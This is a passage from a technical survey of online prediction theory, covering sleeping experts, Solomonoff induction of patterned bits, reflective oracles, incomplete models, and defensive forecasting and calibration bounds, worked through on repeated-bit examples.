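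$$\frac{L + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

items, regardless of the length of the stream. For the eight thresholds of the scale, an error of 0.1 and a 1% chance of failure, this is about 760 times the constant. Simple methods achieve it, such as keeping each item with a fixed probability, as long as the adversary cannot predict the coin tosses. The sample gives accurate frequencies for the items already presented, while the adversary remains free to choose the next item.

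The link between sampling and prediction can fail when there are infinitely many possible outcomes. Suppose each rule outputs either "blank" or its own unique name, and for every set of inputs there is a rule that outputs its name exactly on that set. A learner who guesses "blank" until a name appears makes at most one mistake, because that name identifies the rule. But no small sample can accurately represent every set of inputs at once. Hanneke and colleagues prove that the link can fail even for a class whose Littlestone dimension is 1.

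## Sequences in which only some outcomes follow a rule

Suppose that every even bit repeats the bit before it, while an adversary who knows the learner's forecasts chooses the odd bits. The sequence might begin 00 11 00 00 11. A learner that has learned the rule predicts every even bit correctly. On the odd bits, no strategy does better in the worst case than tossing a coin, so the learner's expected number of errors in 10,000 rounds is 2,500. We call the even rounds *patterned* and the odd rounds *free*.

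A learner can have low regret and still miss this pattern. Suppose the adversary produces 00 11 00 11... and Hedge has two rules, "copy the last bit" and "opposite of the last bit". The copying rule is right on every even bit and wrong on every odd bit after bit 1, while the opposite rule is wrong only on the even bits. Over 10,000 rounds, with the learning rate set for that length, Hedge makes about 5,029 errors in expectation, only 30 more than the better rule, and 2,500 of them fall on even bits. The copying rule predicts every even bit correctly, but it also has to predict the free odd bits, and its errors there cancel its advantage on the even bits.

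### A predictable process plus noise

One could give the learner a hint about the next outcome. *Online Learning with Predictable Sequences* (Rakhlin and Sridharan, 2014) treats a sequence as a predictable process plus adversarial noise. The learner picks a point $f_t$ from a convex set, the environment picks a vector $x_t$, and the loss is their inner product. For bits, $f_t$ can be the probability of guessing 1, with $x_t = +1$ if the bit is 0 and $-1$ if it is 1. The loss is then the probability of an error, apart from an amount that does not depend on the guess.

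The learner also has a guess $m_t$ about $x_t$, which can be any function of the past, such as the last outcome or the outcome one season ago. After each round it adjusts its prediction to the outcome, as an ordinary algorithm would. It then takes an extra step, as if the guessed next outcome had already arrived. The regret against the best fixed point is at most

$$\frac{R^2}{\eta} + \frac{\eta}{2} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert x_t - m_t \rVert^2,$$

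where $\eta$ is the step size and $R^2$ depends on the size of the learner's set. With the best step size, the bound is proportional to the square root of the sum, so the learner pays only for the part of the sequence that its guesses miss. If the guesses are useless, the bound is at most twice the usual one.

In the repeated-bits case, the natural hint is the last outcome on patterned rounds and zero on free rounds. Over 10,000 rounds, this halves the sum and lowers the regret bound for the simplest version of the algorithm from 50 to 35, but predictions of the even bits hardly improve. Noise on the free rounds keeps the best step size at about 0.007, and the learner uses the same step size on the patterned rounds, where the hint is perfect. The hint therefore moves the learner's guess by less than one percentage point. On 00 11 00 11 and so on, the learner's expected number of errors on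 the 5,000 even bits is still about 2,465, with zero regret against the constants. The method works better when every outcome lies close to the predicted trend.

### Universal prediction of the even bits

Solomonoff induction predicts with a mixture of all computable sources, but Solomonoff's theorem assumes that one of them generates the whole sequence. An adversary need not be computable, and the mixture's forecasts aren't computable either, so a sequence that depends on those forecasts may not fit any source in the mixture.

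Dominance holds on every sequence, but it limits only the total loss. For example, suppose a source with weight $2^{-20}$ in the mixture generates each odd bit by a fair coin toss and then repeats it. The source loses one bit per pair, so the mixture loses at most 5,020 bits over 10,000 rounds. If the adversary starts with 1,000 pairs of zeros, the mixture soon gives zeros a high probability, and its total loss over those pairs is nearly 1,000 bits lower than the source's. The mixture could then give nearly 1,000 later even bits a probability of only one half without violating the inequality.

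Marcus Hutter asked in 2004 whether the mixture learns such patterns anyway. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane found in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (2011) that the answer depends on whether the mixture is normalized, which seldom matters elsewhere. Let $M(x)$ be the total weight of the programs whose output begins with the string $x$. Some of these programs print $x$ and then nothing more, so $M(x0) + M(x1)$ is less than $M(x)$, and the raw forecasts for the next bit add up to less than 1. The *normalized* version divides both forecasts by their sum.

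A pattern here is a computable function that takes any history and either predicts the next bit or abstains. Lattimore and colleagues prove that if a pattern predicts infinitely many bits of a sequence and is always right, then the normalized probability of the correct bit tends to 1 on those rounds, whatever the other bits are.

The proof looks at the programs that break the pattern. Because the pattern is computable, one can run any program, check its output, and cut it off at the first bit that contradicts the pattern. This turns each offending program into one that prints a single finite string and stops. The total weight of programs that print exactly $x$ and stop is about $2^{-K(x)}$, where $K(x)$ is the length of the shortest of them. If $x$ is the history up to and including a patterned bit, the probability of the wrong bit is therefore at most a constant times

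$$\frac{2^{-K(x)}}{M(x)}.$$

The error is large only when specifying $x$ and where it ends takes hardly more bits than specifying some sequence that begins with $x$. An adversary can use the free bits to cause this. For example, if it always picks 0, the error is relatively large at easily described rounds such as round $2^{20}$, where a short program can deviate. Lattimore and colleagues complete the proof with a theorem that the ratio goes to zero along every sequence.

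The result also covers some patterns defined only on the histories that actually occur. For example, if the free bits encode one program after another, and each program is followed by the first bit of its output, the normalized mixture eventually predicts those output bits.

Without normalization, the forecasts can fail to converge even on repeated bits. For a large number $n$, the adversary watches a computation that approximates $M$ from below. Whenever one of the two continuations of its string reaches a weight of $2^{-n}$, the adversary appends the other bit. Each step gives up at least $2^{-n}$ of the weight, so the process must stop, leaving both continuations with a weight of at most $2^{-n}$. The string itself has a weight of at least about $2^{-K(n)}$, because the procedure needs only $n$ as input. For $n = 1{,}000$, $K(n)$ is about 20 bits plus a constant, so nearly all the string's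 weight belongs to programs that print nothing further.

The adversary joins many such pieces to form its odd bits. At infinitely many even rounds, a fixed share of the probability is then assigned to neither bit, so the probability of the correct bit does not converge to 1. It always stays above some fixed positive value, however, and dividing each bit's probability by the sum of the two makes the correct bit's probability converge to 1 again.

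### How fast the errors shrink

The 2011 theorem gave no rate, and it relied on an unpublished result from a private communication. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, could not find a public proof of that result. They bound the errors by a different method, which also implies the convergence. Let $e_n$ be the normalized probability of the wrong bit in round $n$, and let $k$ be the length of a program that checks whether a string obeys the pattern. On every sequence that obeys it,

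$$\sum_{n \text{ patterned}} e_n^2 \le c\, k^4\, 2^{2k}$$

for some constant $c$. The plain sum of the errors has no such limit. For infinitely many lengths $N$, there is a sequence of $N$ bits on which it reaches at least the order of

$$\frac{\log N}{(\log \log N)^2}.$$

The growth is very slow. Ignoring the constant, the formula gives about 1 for a million rounds and about 5 for $10^{100}$. The proof uses a pattern in which every even-numbered bit is 0, but repeated bits would also work. For a fully computable sequence, by contrast, the summed error is at most $k \ln 2$ plus a constant.

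The upper bound comes from a game over weights. A program can break the pattern for the first time only once, so the total weight that breaks it, summed over all histories, is at most 1. Bauwens and Kuznetsov construct a second predictor that responds to this breaking weight. Whenever the breaking weight exceeds $1/C$ of the second predictor's weight at $C$ points along one path, the second predictor adds a small amount $\delta$ to its weight along that path. This removes $\delta/C$ of the excess at each of the $C$ points, or $\delta$ in all, so the second predictor never needs a total weight above 1. The breaking weight therefore exceeds $1/C$ of the second predictor's weight at fewer than $C$ points on any path.

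The universal mixture dominates this second predictor only up to a factor of about $2^{-k}$, so the bound is exponential in $k$. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, at most about $2^k/\varepsilon$ patterned rounds have an error above $\varepsilon$. For a 20-bit pattern and an error of 0.1, that is about 10 million rounds. Bauwens and Kuznetsov do not know whether a polynomial bound is possible.

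These results allow errors that shrink like $1/n$, whose sum diverges while the sum of their squares is about 1.64. If the learner guesses each bit at random using its predicted probabilities, its expected number of mistakes equals the summed error, which has no upper limit. If it always guesses the more likely bit, it makes only finitely many mistakes on the patterned rounds, because each one adds at least 1/4 to the finite sum of squares. Neither result determines when the last mistake will come.

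The bound is much better for classification, where an arbitrary input precedes each patterned bit and a fixed rule computes the bit, or label, from that input. Bauwens and Kuznetsov give the example of telling black-and-white films from colour films. The rule may be simple even though any realistic probability distribution over film files is very complex. If a $k$-bit program computes the label within a fixed time limit, the sum of squared errors on the labels is at most

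$$c\, k^3 (\log k)^4,$$

where $c$ depends on the time limit. For $k = 20$, this is about 3 million times the constant, whereas the general bound is about $2 \times 10^{17}$ times its own constant.

The proof follows the halving algorithm. All candidate classifiers make predictions in the same rounds, so the predictor can follow the majority, and the true classifier is in the minority at most $k$ times. Patterns in general may differ in which bits they fix, in which case they share no common set of rounds for a majority vote.

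Even for the simplest classifier, which labels everything 0, the plain sum of the mixture's errors can grow without limit. The sum stays below $k \ln 2$ plus a constant if the mixture consists of programs that predict only the labels and take the inputs as given. Such a mixture assigns no probability to the inputs, so the adversary cannot use them to affect its total loss. But constructing it requires knowing in advance which bits are labels.

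### Comparing the learner with a rule that copies it

A different comparison gives the same kind of bound without that knowledge. The comparison rule predicts the patterned bits with certainty and copies the learner's own forecast on the free rounds. Let $q_t$ be the probability that the learner gave to the bit that occurred in round $t$, and let $h_t$ be the probability that the comparison rule gave it. Suppose the learner's log-loss regret against this rule is at most $k$ bits:

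$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log_2 \frac{h_t}{q_t} \le k.$$

On a free round $h_t = q_t$, so the logarithm is zero. On a patterned round $h_t = 1$. The inequality therefore becomes

$$\sum_{t \text{ patterned}} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_t} \le k.$$

The learner can no longer gain a lead over the comparison rule on the free rounds, because both always get the same score there. If the pattern takes 20 bits to specify, the learner can give the correct bit a probability of one half or less on at most 20 patterned rounds, since each of them uses up at least one of those bits. It can give the correct bit a probability of 0.9 or less on at most 131. The summed error over the patterned rounds is at most $20 \ln 2$, or about 13.9. All this holds on every sequence that obeys the pattern, even if its free bits depend on the learner's forecasts.

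The comparison rule depends on the learner, so one still has to show that some learner has low regret against it. *Sleeping experts*, which can abstain, make this possible. Orabona defines regret against such an expert as the learner's loss minus the expert's, counted only over the rounds in which the expert does not abstain. Chernov and Vovk (2009) prove in *Prediction with expert evaluators' advice* that a learner with $N$ sleeping experts can keep this regret below $(\ln N)/\eta$ for all of them at once, with $\eta = 1$ for log loss and $\eta = 2$ for squared loss.

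The algorithm treats a sleeping expert as if it had made the learner's own forecast. This sounds circular, since the learner's forecast $p$ is itself the weighted average of all the experts' forecasts. But if the awake experts hold a share $v$ of the weight and their average forecast is $\bar p$, then

$$p = v\,\bar p + (1 - v)\,p,$$

and the only solution is $p = \bar p$. So the learner simply averages the awake experts. Mourtada and Maillard (2017), in *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts*, call this the "abstention trick". Under log loss, the learner then multiplies each expert's weight by the probability the expert gave to the outcome, divided by the learner's own. For a sleeping expert this ratio is 1, so its weight doesn't change.

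For the repeated bits, suppose one expert starts with a weight of $2^{-20}$ and is awake only on even rounds, when it predicts a repeat with certainty. A second expert has the rest of the weight and always predicts 0.5. On odd rounds the first expert is asleep, so the adversary cannot lower its weight. On each even round its weight doubles relative to the other's.

| Patterned round | 1 | 16 | 21 | 26 | 31 |
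|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner's probability for the correct bit | 0.500 | 0.515 | 0.750 | 0.985 | 0.9995 |

The learner needs about 20 pairs to find the pattern, and after that it is nearly always right. Its total loss on the even bits approaches 20 bits, so the bound cannot be improved.

The pattern may start partway through the sequence. Mourtada and Maillard apply the abstention trick to experts that arrive late, treating them as asleep until then. If one new expert arrives in round 1,000, the learner's log-loss regret against it is at most about 13.3 bits by round 10,000. In weather forecasting, *Contribution of expert aggregation to temperature prediction part II* (2025) likewise assigns each sleeping expert the weighted average of the awake experts' forecasts.

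### A universal predictor that its own hypotheses can copy

A universal predictor would have to compete with every computable pattern in this way. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) explains that ordinary Solomonoff induction lacks a property called closure. A rule that copies the mixture's forecasts on the free rounds must be able to compute them. Programs can approximate these forecasts but can never compute how close the approximation is, so the copying rule need not belong to the class of sources in the mixture. If it does not, dominance does not apply to it. Giving the programs an oracle, an imaginary device that supplies the forecasts, does not solve the problem, because the mixture of all programs that use the oracle has new forecasts that those programs cannot compute.

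A *reflective* oracle avoids this by answering some questions at random. A program can query the oracle about whether another program, which may use the same oracle, outputs 1 with probability above some threshold. If the probability equals the threshold exactly, the oracle may randomize its answer. Consider a program that queries whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. No fixed answer would be correct. But if the oracle answers with a fair coin toss, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, so the oracle is allowed to randomize.

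With such an oracle, the class of sources contains a predictor that dominates the whole class, and every rule computable from this predictor's forecasts, including the copying rule, is also in the class. The argument above then applies, with $k$ equal to the length of the pattern's description plus a constant that depends on the predictor. Kusum obtains the same kind of guarantee for all computable patterns that sleeping experts provide for a list of patterns. The result is about an idealized predictor, because no ordinary program can act as a reflective oracle, although a program can approximate one in the limit.

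The result extends to noisy patterns. Suppose two computable functions give lower and upper limits on the probability of a 1 in each round. For example, if each even bit repeats the one before it with probability at least 0.9, the limits on even rounds are 0.9 and 1 after a 1, and 0 and 0.1 after a 0. On free rounds, the limits are 0 and 1. The comparison rule uses the learner's forecast if it lies within the limits, and the nearer limit otherwise.

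Let $d_t$ be the distance the rule has to move the forecast. Whatever the true probability is, as long as it lies within the limits, the move reduces the expected log loss by at least $2d_t^2$. Dominance limits how much the rule can gain in total, so

$$2\, \mathbb{E} \sum_{t=1}^{\infty} d_t^2 \le (K + C) \ln 2,$$

where $K$ is the length of the shortest description of the limits and $C$ is a constant. If $K + C$ is 20, the expected number of rounds in which the forecast misses the permitted range by more than 0.1 is at most 693. Lattimore and colleagues had asked whether normalized Solomonoff induction learns patterns that fix only a bit's probability. Kusum's theorem implies that the reflective predictor does, but the question remains open for the ordinary one.

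### Incomplete models

A pair of limits like this is a special case of an *incomplete model*, a hypothesis that constrains some outcomes and leaves the rest open. *Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) represents such a hypothesis as a convex set of probability distributions over whole sequences (any mixture of two distributions in the set is also in the set). For the repeated bits, the set contains every distribution under which the two bits of each pair are certain to match. The true source only has to lie in one of the learner's sets, and an adversary can choose which distribution in that set it is, even in response to the forecasts.

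Kosoy proves that for any countable list of incomplete models satisfying a technical condition, there is a forecaster whose forecasts converge, with probability one, to every model on the list that contains the true source. The forecasts cover later outcomes as well as the next one, so in the repeated-bits case, the forecast probability that the two bits of a pair will match tends to 1 even for a pair 100 pairs ahead. Several incomplete models can be true at once, whereas Solomonoff's theorem has one true source.

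The construction works like a betting market. Imaginary gamblers with limited budgets bet against the forecasts, and the forecaster sets the odds so that the gamblers as a group cannot profit. For each incomplete model, some gamblers would keep winning if the model were true and the forecasts stayed away from it. Since their profits are bounded, the forecasts must approach any model that is true, though the theorem gives no rate of convergence.

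The repeated bits can also be treated as a sleeping experts problem if the goal is only to predict the next outcome. But incomplete models can express partial information about an outcome, while a sleeping expert gives either a full forecast or none. For example, if the outcomes are the numbers 0 to 3, an incomplete model can specify that the next one is odd but not whether it is 1 or 3. With three possible outcomes, a model can set a minimum probability of 0.1 for each at every step, which would be correct for a sensor that gives a uniformly random reading 30% of the time.

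### Acting on an incomplete model

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) extends the idea to a learner that chooses actions. One of its examples is a household robot that can predict how objects will move but knows only loose constraints on what people will do. For each action, a model gives a convex set of probability distributions over what the learner might observe, and the adversary may pick any distribution in the set each round. The value of an action is its expected reward under the worst distribution in its set. Regret is the number of rounds times the value of the best action, minus the learner's expected total reward.

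Suppose a model predicts that arm A's reward can be anything between 0 and 1 and that arm B's reward is at least 0.7 on average. The best guaranteed value is 0.7, so a learner with low regret must average about 0.7 or more. If another model in the class correctly predicts that arm A's reward is at least 0.9, the learner must average about 0.9. The usual comparison with the best action in hindsight would be too demanding here. In some problems with several steps per round, the lower bound on this regret grows exponentially with the number of steps.

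Appel and Kosoy split the problem into estimating and deciding. Their estimator is again a betting market, now with an explicit algorithm for finite classes. They measure its error in a round by the squared Hellinger distance, a measure between 0 and 1 of how far the forecast is from the nearest distribution that the model allows. For a true model in a class of $N$, the errors over all rounds add up to at most

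$$\ln \frac{2N}{\delta}$$

with probability at least $1 - \delta$. This limit does not depend on the number of rounds.

We can apply the bound to the repeated bits by treating each pair as one observation. If the forecast gives the two bits a probability $q$ of matching, its error on that pair is $1 - \sqrt{q}$. With 1,024 models and $\delta = 0.01$, the total error is at most 12.2 with 99% probability. In that case, the forecast gives a match probability of one half or less on no more than 41 pairs.

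Accurate estimates are not enough for good decisions when the model is incomplete. Suppose the model specifies only that arm B's reward is at least 0.7. If the arm gives a reward of 0.8 and the estimator keeps predicting 0.9, the estimator counts as perfectly accurate because both numbers fit the model, but the learner keeps overestimating its reward. Appel and Kosoy therefore add a pessimistic bettor, which profits whenever the forecasts overestimate the reward. With this bettor, the total overestimate is at most of order $\sqrt{T}$.

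For the decisions, they adapt the *decision-estimation coefficient*, which is roughly the worst-case regret per round, under the best choice of actions, over models that the learner cannot yet tell apart from its current estimate. If the coefficient shrinks in proportion to the remaining estimation error, regret grows like $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors. The coefficient does shrink this way in their version of linear bandits, up to a logarithmic factor.

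This regret is still a total, so high rewards early on can offset later failures. In the first example, suppose the environment gives a reward of 0.9 per round for the first half of the game, although the model guarantees only 0.7. The learner could then switch to an arm that gives 0.5 per round for the second half and still finish with no regret.

The theory also covers tasks in which each round is an episode of $H$ steps through $S$ possible states with $A$ actions, and the adversary picks every transition from a set of distributions. Appel and Kosoy prove a regret bound of order $H\sqrt{S^3 A T}$ over $T$ episodes, up to logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound grew like $T^{2/3}$. Their algorithm is not computationally efficient, and it is an open question whether a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ in this setting.

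## Forecasts that pass statistical tests without foresight

The betting markets of Kosoy and of Appel and Kosoy judge forecasts by whether anyone could have profited by betting against them. Calibration is an older test of the same kind. Suppose a forecaster announced a 30% chance of rain on 100 days and it rained on 36 of them, 6 more than the forecast implied. The *calibration error* adds up such discrepancies over all the values the forecaster used:

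$$\sum_{p} \left| m_T(p) - p\, n_T(p) \right|,$$

where $n_T(p)$ is the number of rounds with forecast $p$ and $m_T(p)$ is the number of those rounds in which the outcome was 1. A forecaster is calibrated in the long run if this error grows more slowly than $T$.

A forecaster who knew the true probabilities would be calibrated, by the law of large numbers, so people tend to read good calibration as a sign of knowledge. Philip Dawid proved in 1982 that Bayesian forecasters' own priors assign probability one to their forecasts being calibrated, as Oakes (1985) recounts in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*.

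### A bad sequence for every deterministic forecaster

Dawid also showed that every deterministic forecaster is miscalibrated on some sequence. Vovk (2006), in *Defensive forecasting and competitive on-line prediction*, gives the example:

$$y_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } p_t < 1/2, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The diagonal sequence can also be built from probabilities. The outcome is 1 after every forecast below one half and 0 after every other forecast, so each round adds at least 0.5 to the calibration error. After 10,000 rounds, the error is at least 5,000.

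In Oakes's version, the weather is random, and whenever the forecast is $a$, it rains with some probability other than $a$. If it rains with probability 0.8 whenever the forecast is 0.3, the frequency of rain on those days approaches 0.8. *Failure of Calibration is Typical* (2013) shows that such failures are typical in the topological sense. Bayesian forecasters can still be certain of their own calibration, because a set of sequences can be large in that sense and have prior probability zero.

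### Hiding the forecast behind a coin toss

Dawid's adversary needs to know whether the forecast is above or below one half. In *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), Foster and Vohra let the forecaster randomize and had the adversary choose each outcome before seeing the randomly chosen forecast. They proved that a forecaster can then be calibrated on every sequence. For example, it might toss a coin to choose between 0.49 and 0.51. If the adversary produces ones half the time, both forecasts are off by only about 0.01. If ones come more often, the forecaster moves to a higher pair.

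Dai and Fishelson (2026), in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$*, outline a short proof by Sergiu Hart. Suppose first that the forecaster knows the adversary's strategy, and so knows the probability of a 1 in each round. It forecasts this probability, rounded to the nearest hundredth. Over a million rounds, the rounding adds at most 5,000 to the calibration error. Chance adds at most about 5,000 more, because the rounds are split among about 100 forecast values and the number of 1s at each value differs from its expected number by about 50. The total is at most about 10,000, or 0.01 per round.

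The minimax theorem for two-player games removes the assumption that the forecaster knows the adversary's strategy. If the forecaster has a good reply to each randomized strategy the adversary might use, it also has a single randomized strategy that does equally well against all of them. With the best choice of grid, the error for general $T$ is of order $T^{2/3}$.

Since this forecaster would be calibrated on any sequence, its calibration is no evidence that it knows anything about the sequence it faces.

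### Choosing forecasts that cancel past errors

Hart's proof shows that a calibrated forecaster exists but says little about how it behaves. Defensive forecasting, which Vovk, Akimichi Takemura and Glenn Shafer introduced in 2005, gives explicit rules. Perdomo and Recht begin with the simplest test, whether the average forecast matches the average outcome. Let $e_t = y_t - p_t$ be the error in round $t$, and let $S_t$ be the sum of the errors in the first $t$ rounds. Each round changes the square of this sum by

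$$S_t^2 - S_{t-1}^2 = 2 e_t S_{t-1} + e_t^2.$$

The forecaster can prevent the first term on the right from being positive. If $S_{t-1}$ is positive, it forecasts 1, so $e_t$ is zero or negative. Otherwise it forecasts 0, so $e_t$ is zero or positive. The second term is at most 1, so $S_T^2$ is at most $T$, and the two averages differ by at most $1/\sqrt{T}$ whatever the outcomes are.

If the first forecast is 0, this rule turns out to be the copier described earlier, which predicts the last bit. After round 1 the sum equals $y_1$, so the second forecast is $y_1$. The sum then equals $y_2$, and so on. The forecasts are the outcomes delayed by one round, so the two totals differ only by the final outcome. This is why the copier's averages match to within $1/T$, much closer than the general argument promises. On the sequence 1010... the rule behaves as follows:

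| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of errors before the round | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Forecast | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Outcome | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Sum of errors after the round | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The forecaster is wrong in every round, and each mistake cancels the one before.

The copier even does better on this test than someone who knows the true probabilities. Over 10,000 flips of a fair coin, the errors of a forecaster who always announces 0.5 add up to a sum that is, on average, about 40 away from zero. If the copier starts with 0.5 instead of 0, its sum is never more than 0.5 away from zero. Vovk remarks that it performs its task "too well".

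A forecaster can pass some statistical tests without looking at the data. Suppose a forecaster must name a temperature each day so that the actual temperature is at or below it on 90% of days. Perdomo and Recht describe a rule that names an impossibly high temperature on about nine days in ten and an impossibly low one on the rest. After 1,000 days, the share of days at or below the forecast is within 0.1 percentage points of 90%.

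### The general algorithm

The same method works for many tests at once. A test here is a function that assigns a weight to each round, based on the forecast $p$ and on the context $x$, meaning any information available beforehand. The forecaster passes if its weighted errors average out to nearly zero. Let $\Phi(x, p)$ be the vector of weights from all the tests. Before round $t$ the forecaster computes

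$$S_t(p) = \sum_{s<t} \langle \Phi(x_t, p), \Phi(x_s, p_s) \rangle\, (y_s - p_s).$$

This is a sum of past errors in which a round counts more if the tests treat it like the current one. The forecaster then chooses $p_t$:

1. If $S_t(1) \ge 0$, it forecasts 1.
2. Otherwise, if $S_t(0) \le 0$, it forecasts 0.
3. Otherwise $S_t$ changes sign between 0 and 1, and the forecaster uses binary search to find a $p$ where $S_t(p) = 0$.

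In all three cases, $(y_t - p_t)S_t(p_t)$ is at most zero for both possible outcomes. By the same algebra as before, the squared length of the vector of accumulated errors grows by at most $M^2$ per round, where $M$ is the greatest possible length of $\Phi$. It follows that

$$\left\lVert \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} (y_t - p_t)\,\Phi(x_t, p_t) \right\rVert \le \frac{M}{\sqrt{T}}.$$

This forecaster is deterministic, and the bound holds even if the adversary sees each forecast before choosing the outcome. The bound does not contradict Dawid's result because step 3 requires tests that are continuous in $p$. Strict calibration uses discontinuous tests, such as one that gives weight 1 to a forecast of 0.3 and weight 0 to a forecast of 0.3001. Vovk calls continuity and randomization natural "cheats" for getting around Dawid's sequence.

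### From passed tests to low regret

If forecasts pass these tests, the outcomes look as if the forecasts had generated them. Perdomo and Recht compare the actual outcomes with simulated ones, each drawn by tossing a coin that lands on 1 with probability $p_t$. They prove that if $f(x, p, y)$ is a quantity, such as a loss, for which $f(x,p,1) - f(x,p,0)$ is a weighted sum of the tests, then the average of $f$ over the actual outcomes differs from its expected average over the simulated ones by at most a constant divided by $\sqrt{T}$. They call such forecasts *outcome indistinguishable* with respect to these quantities, a term from Cynthia Dwork and colleagues (2021).

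Suppose a learner takes, in each round, the action that would be best if $p_t$ were the true probability. Low regret against every fixed action follows in three steps:

1. The learner's actual loss is close to its expected loss on the simulated outcomes.
2. On the simulated outcomes, no fixed action has a lower expected loss, since the learner's action is the best one in every round.
3. The expected loss of each fixed action on the simulated outcomes is close to its actual loss.

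The regret is at most $2B\sqrt{2T}$, where $B$ is the most that the outcome can change an action's loss. For squared loss, $B$ is 1 and the best action is to announce $p_t$. Two tests suffice in this case, with weights $1$ and $1 - 2p$. Over 10,000 rounds, the bound is 283.

This forecaster has a regret of only about 50 against Dawid's adversary. By round 10,000, its forecasts alternate between roughly 0.4975 and 0.5025, with a 1 following each lower forecast and a 0 following each higher one. By then the outcomes repeat 1010..., but the forecaster never learns the pattern. Its strict calibration error is at least 5,000. The two tests don't detect this because they give nearly the same weights to both forecasts, and half the outcomes around those values are ones.

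The proof does not cover 0-1 loss, because the best guess jumps from 0 to 1 as the forecast passes one half. No other proof could extend the result to 0-1 loss, since rounding these forecasts to the nearest bit gives a wrong guess in every round.

### What calibration leaves out

The average squared error of a set of forecasts splits into two parts. Let $\bar y(p)$ be the frequency of ones among the rounds with forecast $p$. Then

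$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}(p_t - y_t)^2 = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\big(p_t - \bar y(p_t)\big)^2 + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\big(y_t - \bar y(p_t)\big)^2.$$

The first term is the calibration score, which is zero when every forecast equals the frequency of the event on the rounds where that forecast was made. The second is the refinement score, which measures sharpness and is low when the forecaster sorts the rounds into groups with similar outcomes. Foster and Hart use alternating weather to show the difference between the two. The table adds the copier to their examples.

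| Forecaster on 1010... | Calibration score | Refinement score | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on odd days, 0% on even days | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 75% on odd days, 25% on even days | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| Always 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Copy the last bit, starting with 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The copier separates the ones from the zeros perfectly but gives both groups the wrong forecast. Foster and Hart's "calibeating" procedure corrects this by replacing each forecast with the past frequency of ones on the rounds that had the same forecast. When applied to the copier, it predicts every outcome correctly from round 3 onward. On any sequence, it lowers the average squared error by the original forecaster's calibration score, apart from a term that vanishes over time. The procedure doesn't improve "always 50%" because that forecast already matches the frequency of ones.

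An algorithm can guarantee calibration on every sequence, but it cannot guarantee sharpness. If the outcomes are fair coin flips, every forecaster's refinement score stays close to 0.25. A lower score requires a regularity in the outcomes and a forecaster that uses it. An expert who uses such a regularity but switches to a standard calibration algorithm could become better calibrated and yet forecast worse.

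### How richer tests force prediction

Tests that depend on the context can make a defensive forecaster sharper. If one test covers rounds that follow a 0 and another covers rounds that follow a 1, the algorithm copies the last outcome that followed the same bit. On 1010... this rule makes one mistake, if we count round 1 as following a 0. On 11001100..., however, it is wrong in every round from the third onward. Tests based on the last two bits fix this, but the resulting rule fails on another sequence.

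Context tests help because errors with the same sign cannot cancel. If every outcome in the rounds that a test selects is 1, each error $1 - p_t$ is zero or positive, so their sum can stay small only if the forecasts are close to 1. For the repeated bits from the previous section, we can use one test for even rounds after a 1, another for even rounds after a 0 and a third for odd rounds. Over 10,000 rounds, the total forecast error is then at most 100 on the even rounds after a 1 and at most 100 on those after a 0, whatever the odd bits are.

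Perdomo and Recht use the context in the same way to get low regret against all linear rules of bounded size, which may predict much better than any constant. Vovk's version competes in the long run with every continuous rule that maps the context to a prediction. In both cases, someone has to include the useful information in the context.

### How fast calibration error can shrink

The $T^{2/3}$ rate for calibration error went unimproved for more than two decades. Dagan, Golowich and colleagues lowered the exponent by an unspecified amount in *Breaking the $T^{2/3}$ Barrier for Sequential Calibration* (2024). In October 2026 Dai and Fishelson proved a rate of $T^{0.662942288}$, the first with an explicit exponent below 2/3. Their proof uses the minimax theorem, so it does not provide an efficient algorithm. *Efficient Sequential Calibration with $O(T^{2/3-\epsilon})$ Error Bound* (2026)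 gives an efficient algorithm with an unspecified exponent below 2/3.

These improvements come from deliberately announcing wrong probabilities. Suppose ones have come up on more than 60% of the rounds with a forecast of 0.6, and the forecaster knows the next outcome has a 0.5 probability of being a one, as the first step of Hart's argument allows. The forecaster announces 0.6 again because the expected shortfall of ones will offset the earlier excess.

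Dagan and colleagues use a game to study how far such repairs can go. It is played on a row of cells, which stand for ranges of forecasts. In each round, one player points to an empty cell. The other may erase minus signs to the left of that cell and plus signs to its right, and then puts a plus or a minus in it. The signs record the directions of uncorrected errors, so a strategy that leaves few signs can be turned into a forecaster with low calibration error. The game also gives the best known lower bound on that error, $T^{0.54389}$, which holds even for an oblivious adversary. Ignoring constants, the best achievable error over a million rounds lies between about 1,800 and 9,500.

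The best possible rate is now known for *smooth* calibration error, which uses only tests whose weights change gradually with the forecast. It is of order $\sqrt{T}$, as Ji and Gu (2026) prove in *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration*. Fair coin flips do not force this much error. Always forecasting the true probability of 0.5 gives a smooth error of about $\sqrt{T}$ on them, but a forecaster that slightly biases its forecasts to offset past errors can reduce this to a power of $\log T$.

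Ji and Gu's adversary makes these corrections detectable by raising the probability of a 1 in the next round when the number of ones so far exceeds the sum of the forecasts. To bring the sum of errors back down, the forecaster has to forecast above this raised probability, and a test with weight $1/2 - p$ detects the resulting bias. If the sum of errors reaches $\sqrt{T}/3$ in absolute value, the adversary repeats one bit until the end so that the sum cannot shrink.

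### Forecasts for decision makers

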